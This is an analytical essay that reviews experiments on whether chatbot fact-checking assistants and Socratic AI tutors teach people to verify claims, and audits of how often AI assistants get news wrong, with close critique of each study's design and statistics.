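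These correlations are not enough to support that conclusion. The published percentages imply that they are based on only 48 cases, though the study had 67participants and 49 items, and it is unclear what those cases are. The chatbot asked guiding questions in 40 of them, so the finding compares 40 cases with eight. With so many strategies and three measures of accuracy, a few correlations would look significant by chance. The link between guiding questions and later accuracy only just met the usual threshold for significance.

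It is also hard to tell what caused what. Guiding questions correlated most strongly (0.46) with accuracy *before* the day's conversations. Rani and colleagues think this may reflect learning from earlier weeks. A simpler explanation is that the chatbot treated people differently depending on how well they were already doing. It had instructions to persuade those who were wrong, so it would have given them more facts, and it had little to do for those who were already right except ask questions.

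Encouraging people to verify a story through other outlets was associated with lower accuracy before the conversations (−0.35). The simpler explanation accounts for this too, since the chatbot probably suggested other outlets to people who had got the item wrong. If the strategies had caused the differences in accuracy, telling people to corroborate a story would have made them worse at judging news, which would be very surprising after the classroom trials.

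The evidence that participants became more passive is also weak. Phrases of agreement in their messages rose from 20.9 to 28.5 per cent, but the researchers counted "okay", "sure" and "yes", which people also type when they want to move on. The chatbot also changed, as its questions to participants fell from 36 per cent in week 0 to about 26 per cent in week 4.

Rani and colleagues also asked participants in each session whether the AI had taught them to tell true from false, and sorted them into five types by how their answers changed. They classed 14 people as developing a dependency and eight as growing sceptical. As an example of both types, they quote a participant who said that while the chatbot checked the facts, "I was fairly passive in this process". Another 18 people came to trust the chatbot more and often felt they were learning from it. The researchers describe this as false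 confidence, but the decline they measured is an average over all 67 participants and may not apply to those 18.

### Althea

In *Althea*, Churina, Jaidka and colleagues (2026) included the comparison group that the month-long study lacked. They built Althea, a fact-checking assistant, at the National University of Singapore. It looks up a source's reputation, searches for existing fact-checks, gathers evidence and sets out opposing views. It finds material through Perplexity's search and writes its answers with gpt-oss-120b, a freely downloadable model that OpenAI released in 2025.

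The researchers randomly assigned 640 American adults to three groups, and everyone judged five claims. One true claim was that Duolingo, the language-learning app, had apologised for calling J. K. Rowling "mean" in a German lesson.

The summary group got a verdict from Althea immediately, along with the evidence and its sources. The guided-exploration group worked towards a verdict by choosing which kind of check to run. After each check, Althea asked what they thought and offered a provisional judgment. One participant first checked the source of the Duolingo claim, a post on X, and decided that it was not very credible. Althea replied that this left too little evidence to decide either way. The participant then asked for fact-checks and learned that the fact-checking site Snopes had rated the claim true. This exchange was much closer to a lesson in checking than the conversation about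 Kyrgyzstan was. The control group read other news articles.

The researchers later recruited 321 more people for a self-search group. These participants had no access to Althea and were told to check each claim with whatever websites, tools or strategies they would normally use.

About ten days later, everyone who came back judged five new claims without Althea. All except the self-search group also rejudged their original five claims.

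| Group | Accuracy at once | Original claims, ten days later | New claims, ten days later | Came back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summary | 84.0% | 57.5% | 60.8% | 70.6% |
| Guided exploration | 83.5% | 58.3% | 58.7% | 74.5% |
| Self-search | 73.2% | not tested | 77.1% | 45.8% |
| Control | 59.1% | 49.3% | 61.4% | 67.3% |

People using Althea were about 25 points more accurate than the control group, but ten days later they were no better than the control group on new claims. Guided exploration led people through the steps of checking a claim, yet it had no advantage over a plain verdict, either immediately or later. In interviews that Churina and colleagues held while developing Althea, one user said, "I know why I believe this now, not just what the answer is." People may well feel that way about one claim without being any better at checking the next.

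Much of what Althea taught people about the original claims was gone too. Costello and colleagues' conversations about conspiracy theories had more lasting effects, perhaps because they dealt with beliefs people held firmly, whereas few people have much reason to remember an apology by Duolingo. But forgetting can't fully explain the decline, because the control group had learned nothing about the claims and still did about nine points worse on them the second time. People may have taken less care in the second session.

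Churina and colleagues also report that the guided-exploration group kept its checking habits after losing the accuracy, but their measure cannot show this. They measured how much people's reported use of checking strategies changed between the end of the task and the follow-up, regardless of whether it rose or fell. The group's use of strategies had risen by about 1.4 to 1.5 standard deviations during the task and then changed by roughly the same amount by the follow-up, as one would expect if people had returned to their earlier habits.

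### Why the self-search result is weaker than it looks

The self-search group scored about 16 points higher than any other group on the new claims. Churina and colleagues conclude that "only performing it unaided really helped". There are several reasons to doubt this conclusion, but if it were right, it would strongly support Wineburg and Ziv's view that students should learn to search before they use a chatbot.

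The researchers recruited this group later instead of assigning people to it at random. Its members resembled the others in age, education and politics, but may have differed in ways that nobody measured. Fewer than half of them came back, compared with at least two thirds of every other group. The 147 who returned had scored 75.8 per cent in the first session, against 71.0 per cent for those who did not. That gap could be due to chance, but the people who returned also tended to have more education and higher incomes.

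Churina and colleagues tested how much the uneven return rates could matter by removing the group's best scorers until its return rate effectively matched those of the other groups. Its average on new claims then dropped to between 63 and 67 per cent, depending on the comparison, which was still higher than the other groups' scores but not significantly so. The test is deliberately harsh and leaves only about 100 people. The uneven return rates therefore weaken the result, but for the lead to disappear completely, those who stayed away would have needed to average below 50 per cent, which seems unlikely.

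A bigger problem is that the self-search group did not improve. Among those who returned, accuracy was 75.8 per cent in the first session and 77.1 per cent in the second. The paper reports a gain of about 10 points relative to the control group, but it compares the self-search group's score on new claims with the control group's score on old ones, and the control group found the new claims considerably easier. When both groups are scored on new claims in the second session, the self-search group's lead shrinks slightly, from 17.6 points in the first session to 15.7 in the second.

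In the first session, that advantage could have come just from looking things up. If so, the group should have lost most of it ten days later when they couldn't search, as the Althea users did. It didn't, so either these participants knew more to begin with, a few minutes of searching taught them a surprising amount, or some of them looked up the new claims too. The researchers describe the second test as one without tools, but people took it online and nobody recorded what else they had open. This group had been explicitly encouraged to open new tabs in the first session, and might easily have done so again.

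The self-search group may also have used AI. Its instructions allowed any tool, and the researchers did not log which ones people used. In the interviews, people who tried to check a claim without Althea increasingly turned to chatbots. There is also some doubt about whether the group practised on the same claims as the others, because the example in its published instructions, about arrests by the US Drug Enforcement Administration, is not among the ten claims listed for the experiment.

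Participants also liked the group's second session less, rating it 3.5 out of 5, while every other batch of sessions averaged at least 4.4. If practice without help turns out to teach more, people may need persuading to do it.

### Lasting harm is harder to show than the lack of a lasting gain

The claim that an assistant makes people worse at checking can mean that they do worse than if they had spent the time practising, or that they lose a skill they already had. Trattner shows why the comparison matters with an invented example in which people score 70 per cent after using an assistant, 70 per cent after practising alone and 60 per cent after doing neither. The assistant's users learned as much as the people who practised, even though the assistant seems to have added nothing when compared with practice.

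Althea provides good evidence that one session with an assistant brings no large lasting gain in judging new claims. Participants were randomly assigned to the three original groups, and two of those groups ended up level with the third. The comparison also shows no sign of lasting harm. Both conclusions are approximate, because a rough calculation from the published tests is consistent with anything from a loss of about 10 points to a gain of about 7. It is a reasonable guess that people would have learned more by practising alone, but the only evidence for this comes from the self-search group.

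The month-long study also found no lasting gain, but this result is less certain because harder items in week 4 could have hidden a small gain. The study does not establish lasting harm either. The only clear decline appeared minutes after people had used the chatbot, and boredom or more convincing fakes could have caused it. Karny and colleagues (2024) studied a different kind of task, in which people made a series of decisions in a changing situation. They found that AI help improved performance while it was available, and they detected neither learning nor loss of skill afterwards.

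These results don't show that years of daily use would be harmless. Participants in the month-long study had discussed only eight items with the chatbot before their last start-of-session test, and the typical session with Althea lasted about 15 minutes. The trials that taught students to check claims gave them several hours of teaching. A short session with an assistant may be too little either to teach people anything or to make them forget what they know.

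Both assistants ran on models far weaker than the best ones available in December 2026, but better accuracy alone would probably not have changed the results much. The MIT researchers had removed the items their chatbot got wrong, and Althea reached the right verdict on all ten claims when its developers later compared it with other tools. Professional fact-checkers had also already investigated these claims, which made them easy to look up. A stronger model might still teach better, for instance by noticing what a particular user had misunderstood, but neither experiment tested that.

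### Judging a claim without looking it up

Both experiments measured what people concluded about a new claim, but not whether they checked it. This matters for deciding whether people learned to verify claims, because the main skill of the fact-checkers in the Stanford study was leaving the page. If Checker A had judged minimumwage.com from its home page alone, she might have done no better than the students.

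In week 0 of the month-long study, one participant complained that the chatbot cited no sources and had taught them nothing. By week 4, they said it had taught them to compare many credible sources and to be suspicious of a story that appears on only one site. That is a fair description of corroboration, and a search might well have exposed an invented riot in San Francisco. But the test recorded only an answer of real or fake and a confidence rating. Learning to corroborate would have shown up in the participant's results only if they searched during the test, and even then the researchers would not have known why their answers had improved.

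The participant may equally have learned to describe good checking without doing it, like the civics students who reported using strategies that hardly appeared in their work. A test of cold judgment cannot show which happened. It mostly measures what people already know about a subject and how well they spot suspicious details, which is a form of vertical reading. The lack of improvement in both experiments is therefore weaker evidence against learning than it would be if participants had been free to search and researchers had watched them.

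Trattner proposes a better design. One group would practise judging claims with an assistant that gives its verdict first, and a second with one that shows the evidence and asks for a judgment before revealing its verdict. A third group would practise without AI, and a fourth would spend the time on something unrelated. One to two weeks later, all four groups would judge new claims without AI. The researchers would decide in advance whether to allow ordinary web searches, since tests with and without the web measure different abilities. If they allowed searches, they could log them and the sources people opened. The experiment still would not show whether people had formed a habit of verifying claims, because participants would know they were supposed to judge the ones they were given.

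## Whether asking questions teaches more than giving answers

A common proposal for reducing dependence is to build an assistant that asks questions instead of giving answers. Developers often call this Socratic questioning. When an assistant tells a user that a photograph comes from a different country than its caption says, she doesn't have to doubt the caption, find the original or compare the two herself. If it asks her where she thinks the photograph comes from, she has to do some of that work, and people generally get better at what they practise.

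A question gives people practice only if they can work out the answer. Someone who has no idea how to trace a photograph won't learn to do it from being asked where it came from. The assistant must then leave them stuck, show them how, or ask a question so leading that it gives the answer away.

### Questions that point to the flaw

An early experiment, *Don't Just Tell Me, Ask Me* (Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2023), had 204 people judge whether statements about divisive social issues were logically valid. It compared their judgments when they had no help, when an AI system explained the reasoning, and when the system turned the same kind of information into a question. In an example from Business Digest's *Don't believe everything AI tells you*, the statement was that violent video games cause aggression, because one player had stabbed another after losing at Counter-Strike. The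 AI system asked whether one aggressive player means that anyone who plays will be aggressive.

People were better at recognising flawed statements when an AI system asked them questions than when it gave them explanations or when they had no help. The project's web page, MIT Media Lab's *AI Systems that Use Questioning to Improve Critical Thinking*, adds that the questions made people want more information before they made up their minds. That effect would be useful in a fact-checking assistant, although people who want more information may not go on to look for it.

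The example also shows why the study is weak evidence about teaching. Anyone who reads that question can see what is wrong with the argument, so it works as a hint. The AI system was always correct, whereas a real assistant will sometimes hint at a flaw that isn't there. And people had the questions in front of them while they judged the statements, so the study measured their accuracy with help, not what they could do later on their own. Microsoft's *AI-framed questioning*, a page of advice for developers, recommends the technique. It also warns that measures against overreliance can backfire and advises developers to test them on their own users.

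In *Tackling the Root of Misinformation by Teaching Laypeople about Logical Fallacies* (2026), Shi, Wang and colleagues built a tutor that argues with the learner at length. They first had OpenAI's GPT-4o play both a teacher and a student who believed a fallacy. GPT-4o taught poorly. In 53 per cent of the conversations it never directly challenged the student, and in 90 per cent it relied on a single tactic, suggesting that the student consider the broader context.

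Their own system, LFTutor, uses Stephen Toulmin's scheme, which Caulfield also borrowed, to decide what to ask. If the learner makes a claim without evidence, LFTutor asks for evidence. If she gives evidence but doesn't explain how it supports the claim, it asks about the missing assumption. It challenges the argument only once all the parts are there. It also keeps a list of the points in dispute so that the learner can't keep returning to the same ones, and a second check makes sure each reply follows the chosen tactic.

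LFTutor is a more serious attempt at teaching than a single leading question, but so far the only evidence for it is that people thought it helped. Twenty people debated with both LFTutor and a plainer chatbot, and rated LFTutor's helpfulness 4.15 out of 5 and the other chatbot's 3.35. Shi and colleagues didn't test whether anyone could spot a new fallacy afterwards.

### Five steps with a chatbot

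Jaidka, Mujtahid and colleagues (2026), in *Chatbot Engagement Does Not Always Beget Metalearning*, tested whether people keep any skill after they stop using a chatbot that asks them questions. Between October 2024 and February 2025, they randomly assigned about 4,280 people in the United States, India and Singapore to four groups. The paper reports a sample of about 2,200, which counts only the chatbot and control groups.

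The items paired real photographs with misleading captions. One photograph showed an Amish parade in support of Donald Trump in Ohio in 2020. The caption said that over 200,000 Amish voters had registered to vote for him in Pennsylvania in 2024. Because the photographs are real, looking at them closely doesn't help much, and a person has to find out where they came from.

The control group read unrelated news. A second group got links to the sources, and a third read a fact-check. The fourth group talked to a chatbot that ran on Meta's Llama 3.1 and followed a five-step script. It asked participants whether the picture matched the caption, and then whether the caption matched the evidence. Next it had them consider the source of the claim and the surrounding evidence. It summed up and gave a verdict only in the fifth step.

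A published conversation about the Amish parade shows how this could go wrong. The chatbot asked an American participant to describe the picture, and the participant replied, "I believe that was a good topic." The chatbot moved on to its next question anyway. It then supplied the original article, an excerpt and the original caption, and asked how they related to the claim. The participant noted that Ohio has many Amish people and thought this made the march "more truthful". The chatbot pointed out that the claim was about a different state and year, and asked for a possible explanation. After another vague reply, it said the claim was probably misleading.

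This participant finished the lesson without noticing the mismatch it depended on. Even an attentive participant would have missed the most useful practice, because the chatbot had already done the hard part of checking a photograph, which is finding the original article.

The table compares each group with the control group, on scales from 1 to 5. The last column shows how much each group's lead or deficit in discernment had changed a week later.

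| Group | Discernment at once | Willingness to share false claims | Change in discernment a week later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Links | +0.01 | −0.16 | +0.02 |
| Written fact-check | +0.03 | −0.14 | −0.01 |
| Chatbot | +0.06 | −0.16 | −0.10 |

At first, only the chatbot improved discernment by a statistically significant amount, and the gain was tiny. The average score was 3.27, compared with 3.21 in the control group, a difference of 0.097 standard deviations (p = .023). The six-hour Bihar course produced a gain about three times as large, though on a different test. All three kinds of help reduced people's willingness to share false claims by about the same amount, so a list of links worked as well as a conversation for that purpose.

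### One week later

About 2,100 people returned roughly a week later and judged some claims without help before the researchers gave them a second round of fact-checks. No group had a lasting advantage. The chatbot group had lost 0.10 points relative to the control group, a borderline result (p = .090), since chance alone would produce a change at least that large about 9 per cent of the time.

Jaidka and colleagues read this as a sign that the conversation itself did some harm. They argue that a responsive, confident chatbot leads people to trust its verdict instead of learning its procedure, and note that the effect of the richest form of help faded most. The conversation logs provide some support for this. Few participants said anything substantive after the chatbot's summary, and most of those who did accepted the verdict, including one who wrote, "I will accept this as fact."

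But the chatbot group also had the largest gain to lose. If every group had returned to the level of the control group, the chatbot group would have dropped by about 0.06 points, the fact-check group by 0.03 and the links group by 0.01. The changes in the table are statistically indistinguishable from these drops. The trial therefore provides good evidence that the chatbot produced no sizeable lasting gain in discernment, but little evidence that it left people worse at judging claims than if they had never used it.

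The results also differed between countries:

- **India:** The chatbot group's decline was similar on new claims and on claims it had seen before. Jaidka and colleagues suggest that the chatbot may have made people slightly worse at judging new claims. However, these people's first scores included the benefit of the chatbot's help, so their scores on new claims would fall even if they had merely learned nothing they could transfer.
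- **Singapore:** The decline was limited to repeated claims, a result that rests on just over 100 people.
- **United States:** There was no consistent decline. On repeated claims, all three groups that had received help improved by about half a point relative to the control group, and on new claims they did not improve. Jaidka and colleagues think people did better because they had seen the claims before. The control group had seen them before too, though, so it seems more likely that people remembered the corrections.

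The samples differed in too many ways to support a cultural explanation. The Americans took part in the weeks before a presidential election, and more than a third of them were 65 or older. Nearly two thirds of the Indian participants were under 35, and each saw only two or three of the six items. The Indian figures are also inconsistent, because the paper reports assigning 781 people in India to the chatbot or control group but includes 888 in its comparison of those groups.

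The other problem is low statistical power. Power is the chance that a study will detect an effect of a given size if the effect is real, and researchers usually aim for at least 80 per cent. Jaidka and colleagues put it at 24 to 41 per cent for the main follow-up comparisons within countries, and at 49 per cent when they combined the three countries. Tests with such low power often miss real effects and tend to overestimate the ones they detect.

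Two of the results for single countries did reach significance, and the researchers consider them trustworthy because their calculated power was 92 and 69 per cent. But they calculated power from the observed effects, and a large observed effect always appears well powered, so the calculation adds nothing to the original result. The researchers also found no significant difference between the countries (p = .77) and concluded that the decline didn't vary, but a test with so little power could easily have missed a difference.

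The follow-up recorded people's ratings but not whether they looked anything up, so it could have missed people who had learned to search for a photograph's origin. The test of Althea had the same limitation, and its guided-exploration group also did no better on new claims.

### Time spent chatting is time not spent looking

In *Can You Tell Me?*, Bink, Risius and colleagues (2026) recorded what people looked at. They gave each of 261 people one of three medical questions, such as whether traction, a treatment that stretches the spine, helps lower back pain. One group had an ordinary search engine. Another also had an AI overview, a short answer above the search results that the researchers had deliberately made wrong. The last group had the wrong overview and a "Digital Literacy Copilot", a chatbot built on Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. The researchers told it to coach people in methods such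 as lateral reading and SIFT without answering the medical question.

| | Search only | Wrong overview | Wrong overview and copilot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answered correctly | 65.9% | 43.2% | 52.2% |
| Opened at least one result | 85.2% | 64.2% | 42.4% |
| Results opened by those who opened any | 2.00 | 1.88 | 1.62 |
| Results opened per person, counting everyone | 1.7 | 1.2 | 0.7 |

The wrong overview clearly misled people. The copilot group did better than those who saw the overview alone, but the nine-point difference could be due to chance. The copilot group also did about 14 points worse than people with search only (p = .043). Bink and colleagues didn't count this as significant because they were testing four hypotheses and had set a stricter threshold of .0125. They then say that the copilot group matched people with search only, which is too generous, because a difference that misses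 the stricter threshold may still be real.

The copilot was meant to get people to look at more sources. The paper reports no significant difference in how many results people viewed, but the published averages match the total number of clicks only if they leave out everyone who opened no results. When those people are included, people with the copilot opened less than half as many results as people with search only.

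Bink and colleagues explain this as a trade-off between chatting and exploring. Conversations with the copilot lasted about three minutes on average, in a study the researchers expected to take seven, and almost everyone who used it did so before searching. By the time they reached the search results, they may have been tired or felt they had done enough. Participants earned a flat one pound, so they had little reason to stay longer. Someone worried about her own back might well chat with the copilot and still explore the search results.

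Exploring less probably made people less accurate. Those who opened at least one result answered correctly 62 per cent of the time, compared with 40 per cent of those who opened none. But exploration can't explain the whole gap, because the group given only search opened the most results and also never saw the incorrect overview.

Opening more results wouldn't have been enough, however. Among the search results whose short extracts gave only one view of whether a treatment worked, about twice as many were positive as negative. When people's first click after a search was on one of these one-sided results, they chose a positive one 97 per cent of the time. The correct answer was yes for melatonin and jet lag, which 89 per cent of people got right, and no for the other two treatments, which only 42 and 33 per cent got right. These people needed click restraint and some way to tell a good medical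 source from a poor one.

The copilot couldn't help them much with either, because it received only the messages they typed to it and had no access to their searches, the results or the pages they opened. It could recommend checking a source's reputation, but it couldn't detect that someone had just clicked on a shop selling the treatment.

Some participants liked the questions. One said the copilot "made me think rather than just searching without thinking", but another told the copilot, "this isnt helping, if i knew that i wouldnt need you", which is a fair objection to questioning beginners. In *Understanding the Effects of AI-Assisted Critical Thinking on Human-AI Decision Making*, Tian, Amin and Yin (2026) similarly found that a system that supports critical thinking during decisions reduced overreliance but took more mental effort. It was particularly useful to some people who already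 knew AI well.

Bink and colleagues tested everyone in a single session, so the trial can't show whether participants learned anything from the copilot that would have helped with a later search.

### Tutors in other subjects

Experiments in school subjects are useful evidence because some end with an exam that students take without AI. The best known, reported in *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024), followed nearly 1,000 students at a high school in Turkey through four 90-minute mathematics sessions in the autumn of 2023. In each session, a teacher reviewed a topic and the students practised problems, then took an exam on very similar ones without books or computers.

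For the practice period, the researchers gave some classes GPT-4 in a plain chat window. Other classes had a guarded tutor, also running on GPT-4, that was instructed to give hints without revealing the answer. Teachers had supplied this tutor with the correct solution to each problem and a list of common mistakes. The remaining classes had only their textbooks and notes.

Practice grades were 48 per cent higher with the plain chatbot than with books alone, and 127 per cent higher with the guarded tutor. In the exam, students who had practised with the plain chatbot scored 17 per cent lower than those who had used only books. Students who had used the guarded tutor scored about the same as the books-only group.

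*Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, an earlier version of the paper, examines whether the plain chatbot's many mistakes might have taught students the wrong methods. When the researchers asked the chatbot "What is the answer?", the most common message from students, it was right only 51 per cent of the time. But exam scores were not clearly lower on the kinds of problem where it made the most reasoning errors. Bastani and colleagues conclude that students mainly used the chatbot as a "crutch" and so missed the practice. Better models that make fewer mistakes wouldn't solve this problem by themselves.

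The students also misjudged their own learning. Those with the plain chatbot didn't think they had learned less, and those with the guarded tutor thought they had done significantly better in the exam. This is a reason not to treat the favourable ratings of LFTutor as strong evidence of learning.

The trial supports hints over ready-made answers, but only as a way to avoid harm. Students who used the guarded tutor more than doubled their practice grades but learned no more than students who used their books. In the fractions experiment by Liu and colleagues, people who asked for hints likewise did about as well later as people who had worked alone. But Bastani and colleagues changed two things at once by giving the guarded tutor both the teachers' solutions and instructions to withhold the answer. The exam also came at the end of the same session, so it didn't measure how much the students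 remembered weeks later.

Giving people information can also teach them. *ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help* reports an experiment in which 274 people worked on mathematics problems. Those who got help written by ChatGPT improved by 17 per cent, while those who got no help improved by less than 2 per cent.

AI systems that explain their advice usually give only their own reasoning. *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* (2024) compares this with explanations that set the AI's reasoning beside the answer a person would probably give. The contrasting explanations improved people's own skills more, and people's decisions were no less accurate. A fact-checking assistant could do something similar by telling the user that a .org address might make a site look trustworthy, but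 that anyone can register one. Although this is a statement rather than a question, it addresses a mistake the user is likely to make next time.

*Effective Personalized AI Tutors via LLM-Guided Reinforcement Learning* (Chung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports on a five-month programming course at ten high schools in Taipei. The platform combined a chatbot with an algorithm that chose each student's next practice problem, partly based on the student's conversations with the chatbot. Students with this adaptive sequence scored 0.15 standard deviations higher on a final exam taken without AI than students with a fixed sequence. The paper's analysis suggests that they did better because they were more engaged. The gain came from choosing suitable practice problems, not from whether the chatbot asked questions or gave answers.

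These successes are a small part of a large literature. Adak, Hazra and colleagues reviewed 88 studies of conversational AI tutors in *Do LLM Tutors Actually Teach?* (October 2026). Most of the studies assessed how good the tutoring looked. Only ten measured whether people learned anything, and only one of those tested transfer or delayed retention. The researchers answer the title's question with a "conditional yes", which depends on how the tutor structures the teaching, whether students engage with it, what the alternative is and when students are tested. One of the tutors, Ruffle&Riley, engaged students more than reading did but gave them no significant short-term advantage in learning.

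### Practice, feedback and fading

The tutors that worked, or at least did no harm, had several things that the fact-checking chatbots lacked, including a plan for practice. The Taipei students worked through programming problems for five months, and the Turkish students practised the kinds of problem that would be in the exam. The three-country chatbot took people through more than one claim, but it found the evidence for them each time. Its users practised answering questions about evidence but didn't get the practice they needed in finding it.

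How much practice people need is uncertain. *Exploring the effect of GenAI on learning outcomes in higher education*, a 2026 analysis combining many earlier studies, found no significant difference in effect between longer and shorter programmes. Adding more sessions with the same chatbot may not help much, but practice could still matter, because long and short programmes also differ in other ways.

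Feedback on what the learner has done probably matters more. A mathematics tutor given the solution and the usual mistakes can identify where a student went wrong. The search copilot had no access to what its users were doing, and the three-country chatbot thanked people for answers that made no sense. This is a common weakness. Adak and colleagues found that only 14 of the 88 studies used an estimate of the student's knowledge to decide what the tutor should do next.

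It is harder to give feedback on checking claims than on algebra, because there are many acceptable ways to investigate a website. But the online nutrition course did so by letting students compare their own evaluation of a source with a researcher's. An assistant could do the same by asking the user to investigate first, then showing the searches it would have made and why it chose one result over another.

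Fading, the gradual withdrawal of a tutor's help, has the weakest direct evidence, even though theories of apprenticeship depend on it. Neither the Turkish trial nor the three-country trial tested it. In the Turkish trial, students lost access to the guarded tutor all at once when the exam began. In the three-country trial, the script gave as much help with the last claim as with the first.

Jaidka and colleagues propose a chatbot that would demonstrate once how to check a claim from start to finish, then ask the user to supply more and more of the steps over several claims, with time in between. For a misleading photograph, it might first show how to run a reverse image search, which looks for other copies of a picture online. With the next photograph, it could ask the user to run the search and paste in the results. Later it might ask only what the user would do first. Jaidka and colleagues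 haven't tested this design. A fair trial would compare it with a written lesson that includes the same amount of practice, because otherwise any improvement might come from the practice rather than the questions.

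## How often assistants are wrong, and whether users notice

Nobody has yet shown that a chatbot can teach people the steps of checking a claim, and many people who ask one about a claim just want the answer. Philosophers who defend deference would say they may believe that answer, provided the assistant is reliable. Recent audits have found failure rates from about 25 to 90 per cent. The rates vary mainly because the auditors asked different questions and marked the answers differently.

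### Propaganda, fake pictures and the news

The most encouraging test is *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), which the American public broadcaster NPR ran with NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites. They took 15 false stories that Russia, China, Iran or actors aligned with them had spread since December 2025. For each story, they wrote one neutral question and one that assumed the story was true and asked why it had happened. In mid-July 2026 they put the 30 questions to six chatbots with web access (ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot, Meta AI, Grok and Claude) and four search engines (Google, Bing, DuckDuckGo and Yandex).

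On average, the six chatbots debunked the false stories about three-quarters of the time. To count, an answer had to correct the story at the start, analyse the story or its sources accurately, and reach the right conclusion. When asked why Ukraine had bombed a historic monastery that Russia had in fact shelled, all six corrected the premise. Meta AI fell short on a question about Ukrainian soldiers who had supposedly stayed in France illegally after medical treatment. It attributed the story to the magazine *Le Point*, which had never published it, and mentioned only in the sixth paragraph that it could find no official confirmation.

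The chatbots also failed less often than the search engines. Both were graded leniently. A chatbot passed if its answer challenged the story at all, and a search engine passed if even one relevant link on the first page did not repeat the story uncritically. A reader would still have had to find that link, so the chatbots' practical advantage may be larger than the test measured. The AI summaries above the search results did worse than the ordinary links. Google's summaries debunked most of the stories, Bing's failed on most, and DuckDuckGo's fell in between.

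Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, published a much less favourable analysis in the same month, August 2026. Since February, its reporters had routinely asked Grok, ChatGPT and several Gemini models a neutral question about the claims they were checking, just before publishing their own articles. In five months they recorded 39 major errors. Most of the models accepted an AI-generated picture of a cabin window on a Ryanair flight as real, and Grok mistook a fire near Glasgow Central station for an Iranian missile attack on Tel Aviv. Full Fact does not report how many questions its reporters asked, so the error rate is unknown.

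Google objected that Full Fact had used out-of-date models through a channel meant for developers, and said that the Gemini website "consistently debunked" the same claims when the company tested them. By then, Gemini could presumably find Full Fact's articles on those claims, so the retest doesn't show how it would have answered when the claims were new.

The largest audit is *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), by the European Broadcasting Union (EBU) and the BBC. Journalists from 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries marked 2,709 answers to questions about the news, given by the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity in May and June 2025, more than a year before NPR's test. They found at least one significant fault in 45 per cent of the answers, and a significant problem with accuracy in 20 per cent. Weeks after Leo XIV became pope, ChatGPT, Copilot and Gemini each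 gave at least one answer that named his predecessor, Francis, as pope, and Copilot's answer also included the date of Francis's death. The EBU was still citing the audit's results in July 2026, according to Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026).

### Why the audits disagree

Much of the disagreement comes from what the auditors counted as a failure. EBU's *Largest study of its kind shows AI assistants misrepresent news content* (2025), the press release for the audit, put the 45 per cent figure in its headline. That figure includes answers with missing or unsuitable sources and answers with too little context, so "misrepresent" is too strong for some of them. Gemini also raises the figure a good deal, because 72 per cent of its answers had significant sourcing problems. Without Gemini, the figure is about a third. On accuracy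 alone, all four assistants were similar, with significant problems in 18 to 22 per cent of answers.

The company Forum AI found an even wider gap when it put more than 3,100 questions to ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok. According to News Times' *Chatbots struggle with news accuracy and sourcing ahead of US midterms* (2026), nearly 36 per cent of the answers about elections contained a factual error, while 90 per cent failed on accuracy, bias or choice of sources. The lower figure is a better guide to whether to believe an assistant's verdict, because the higher one also reflects Forum AI's views about balance and good sources.

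Whether assistants seem to be improving can depend on how refusals are counted. The Decoder reports that in NewsGuard's tests of ten chatbots, the share of answers repeating false information rose from 18 per cent in August 2024 to 35 per cent a year later, while refusals fell from 31 per cent to zero. The share of correct debunks must therefore have risen from about 51 to 65 per cent. The failure rate fell from 49 to 35 per cent if refusals count as failures, but nearly doubled if only false answers do. A refusal is surely a smaller problem than a false answer for a user who might then search the web.

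The choice of questions matters just as much. All the stories in NPR's test were false, so it measures how often assistants fall for propaganda but not how often they reject something true. A chatbot that denied everything would have scored perfectly. The EBU's broadcasters took their common questions from ones that audiences had asked. Leaving sourcing aside, they found significant faults in 9 per cent of the answers about how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup, and in 47 per cent of those about how many people had died in an earthquake in Myanmar. Each broadcaster also asked the assistants to use its own reporting where possible. Few users do that, and it may have caused some of the sourcing problems.

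The earthquake was difficult partly because the death toll kept changing. Another problem with new claims is the data void that misled people in the search experiments by Aslett and colleagues. Full Fact deliberately asked its questions before its own articles were available. Once the articles were online, all the models that had been wrong about the Ryanair picture answered correctly, but two Gemini models still accepted a fake image of Earth from the Artemis II space mission. Morgan Wack, who studies digital persuasion at the University of Zurich, told NPR that assistants are wrong more often when questionable sources are plentiful and reliable ones scarce.

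Reliable outlets can also spread mistakes. In June 2025, NewsGuard traced a false claim to reports in the *Telegraph* and on the Australian site News.com.au that China had sent a military cargo plane to Iran. Chatbots repeated the claim as fact. A person reading laterally might have made the same mistake, since both outlets have good reputations.

Of the 39 errors on Full Fact's list, 32 involved pictures or videos. OpenAI objected that Full Fact's questions contained links to social media posts instead of the image or video files, which may have made the task harder. That is a fair objection if the test is meant to measure the models' abilities, but people in a hurry will often paste in a link too. For Full Fact's *Google Lens's AI overviews shared misleading information about images* (2025), reporters searched with screenshots from misleading videos, and Google's AI summaries failed to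 correctly identify at least ten of the clips.

Claims with mixed or missing evidence are also hard for assistants to judge. Before their experiment, Churina and colleagues tested Althea on a standard collection of claims from fact-checking organisations. Scores ranged from 0 to 1, and were higher when a system found more of the claims in a category and wrongly included fewer others. Althea scored 0.80 on refuted claims and 0.68 on supported ones, but only 0.23 on claims where the evidence conflicted or was insufficient. The three other systems in the comparison did even worse on that last category. An assistant may therefore give a firm verdict when the evidence doesn't support one.

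None of these audits used a random sample of what people ask assistants to check, so there is no good estimate of how often assistants' verdicts are wrong overall. Assistants are clearly much more likely to be right about an old claim that fact-checkers have already dealt with than about a picture from an explosion that morning.

### Whether users catch the errors

ChatGPT's mistakes misled people in two experiments from 2024. In *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment*, DeVerna and colleagues showed people news headlines with ChatGPT's judgment of each. ChatGPT recognised most of the false headlines, but on average its help did not make people better at telling true headlines from false ones. They became less inclined to believe true headlines that it had wrongly called false, and more inclined to believe false ones it was unsure about. In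 *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, Si and colleagues compared ChatGPT's explanations with retrieved passages of evidence. People checked claims about as accurately with either and faster with the explanations, but they relied too much on explanations that were wrong.

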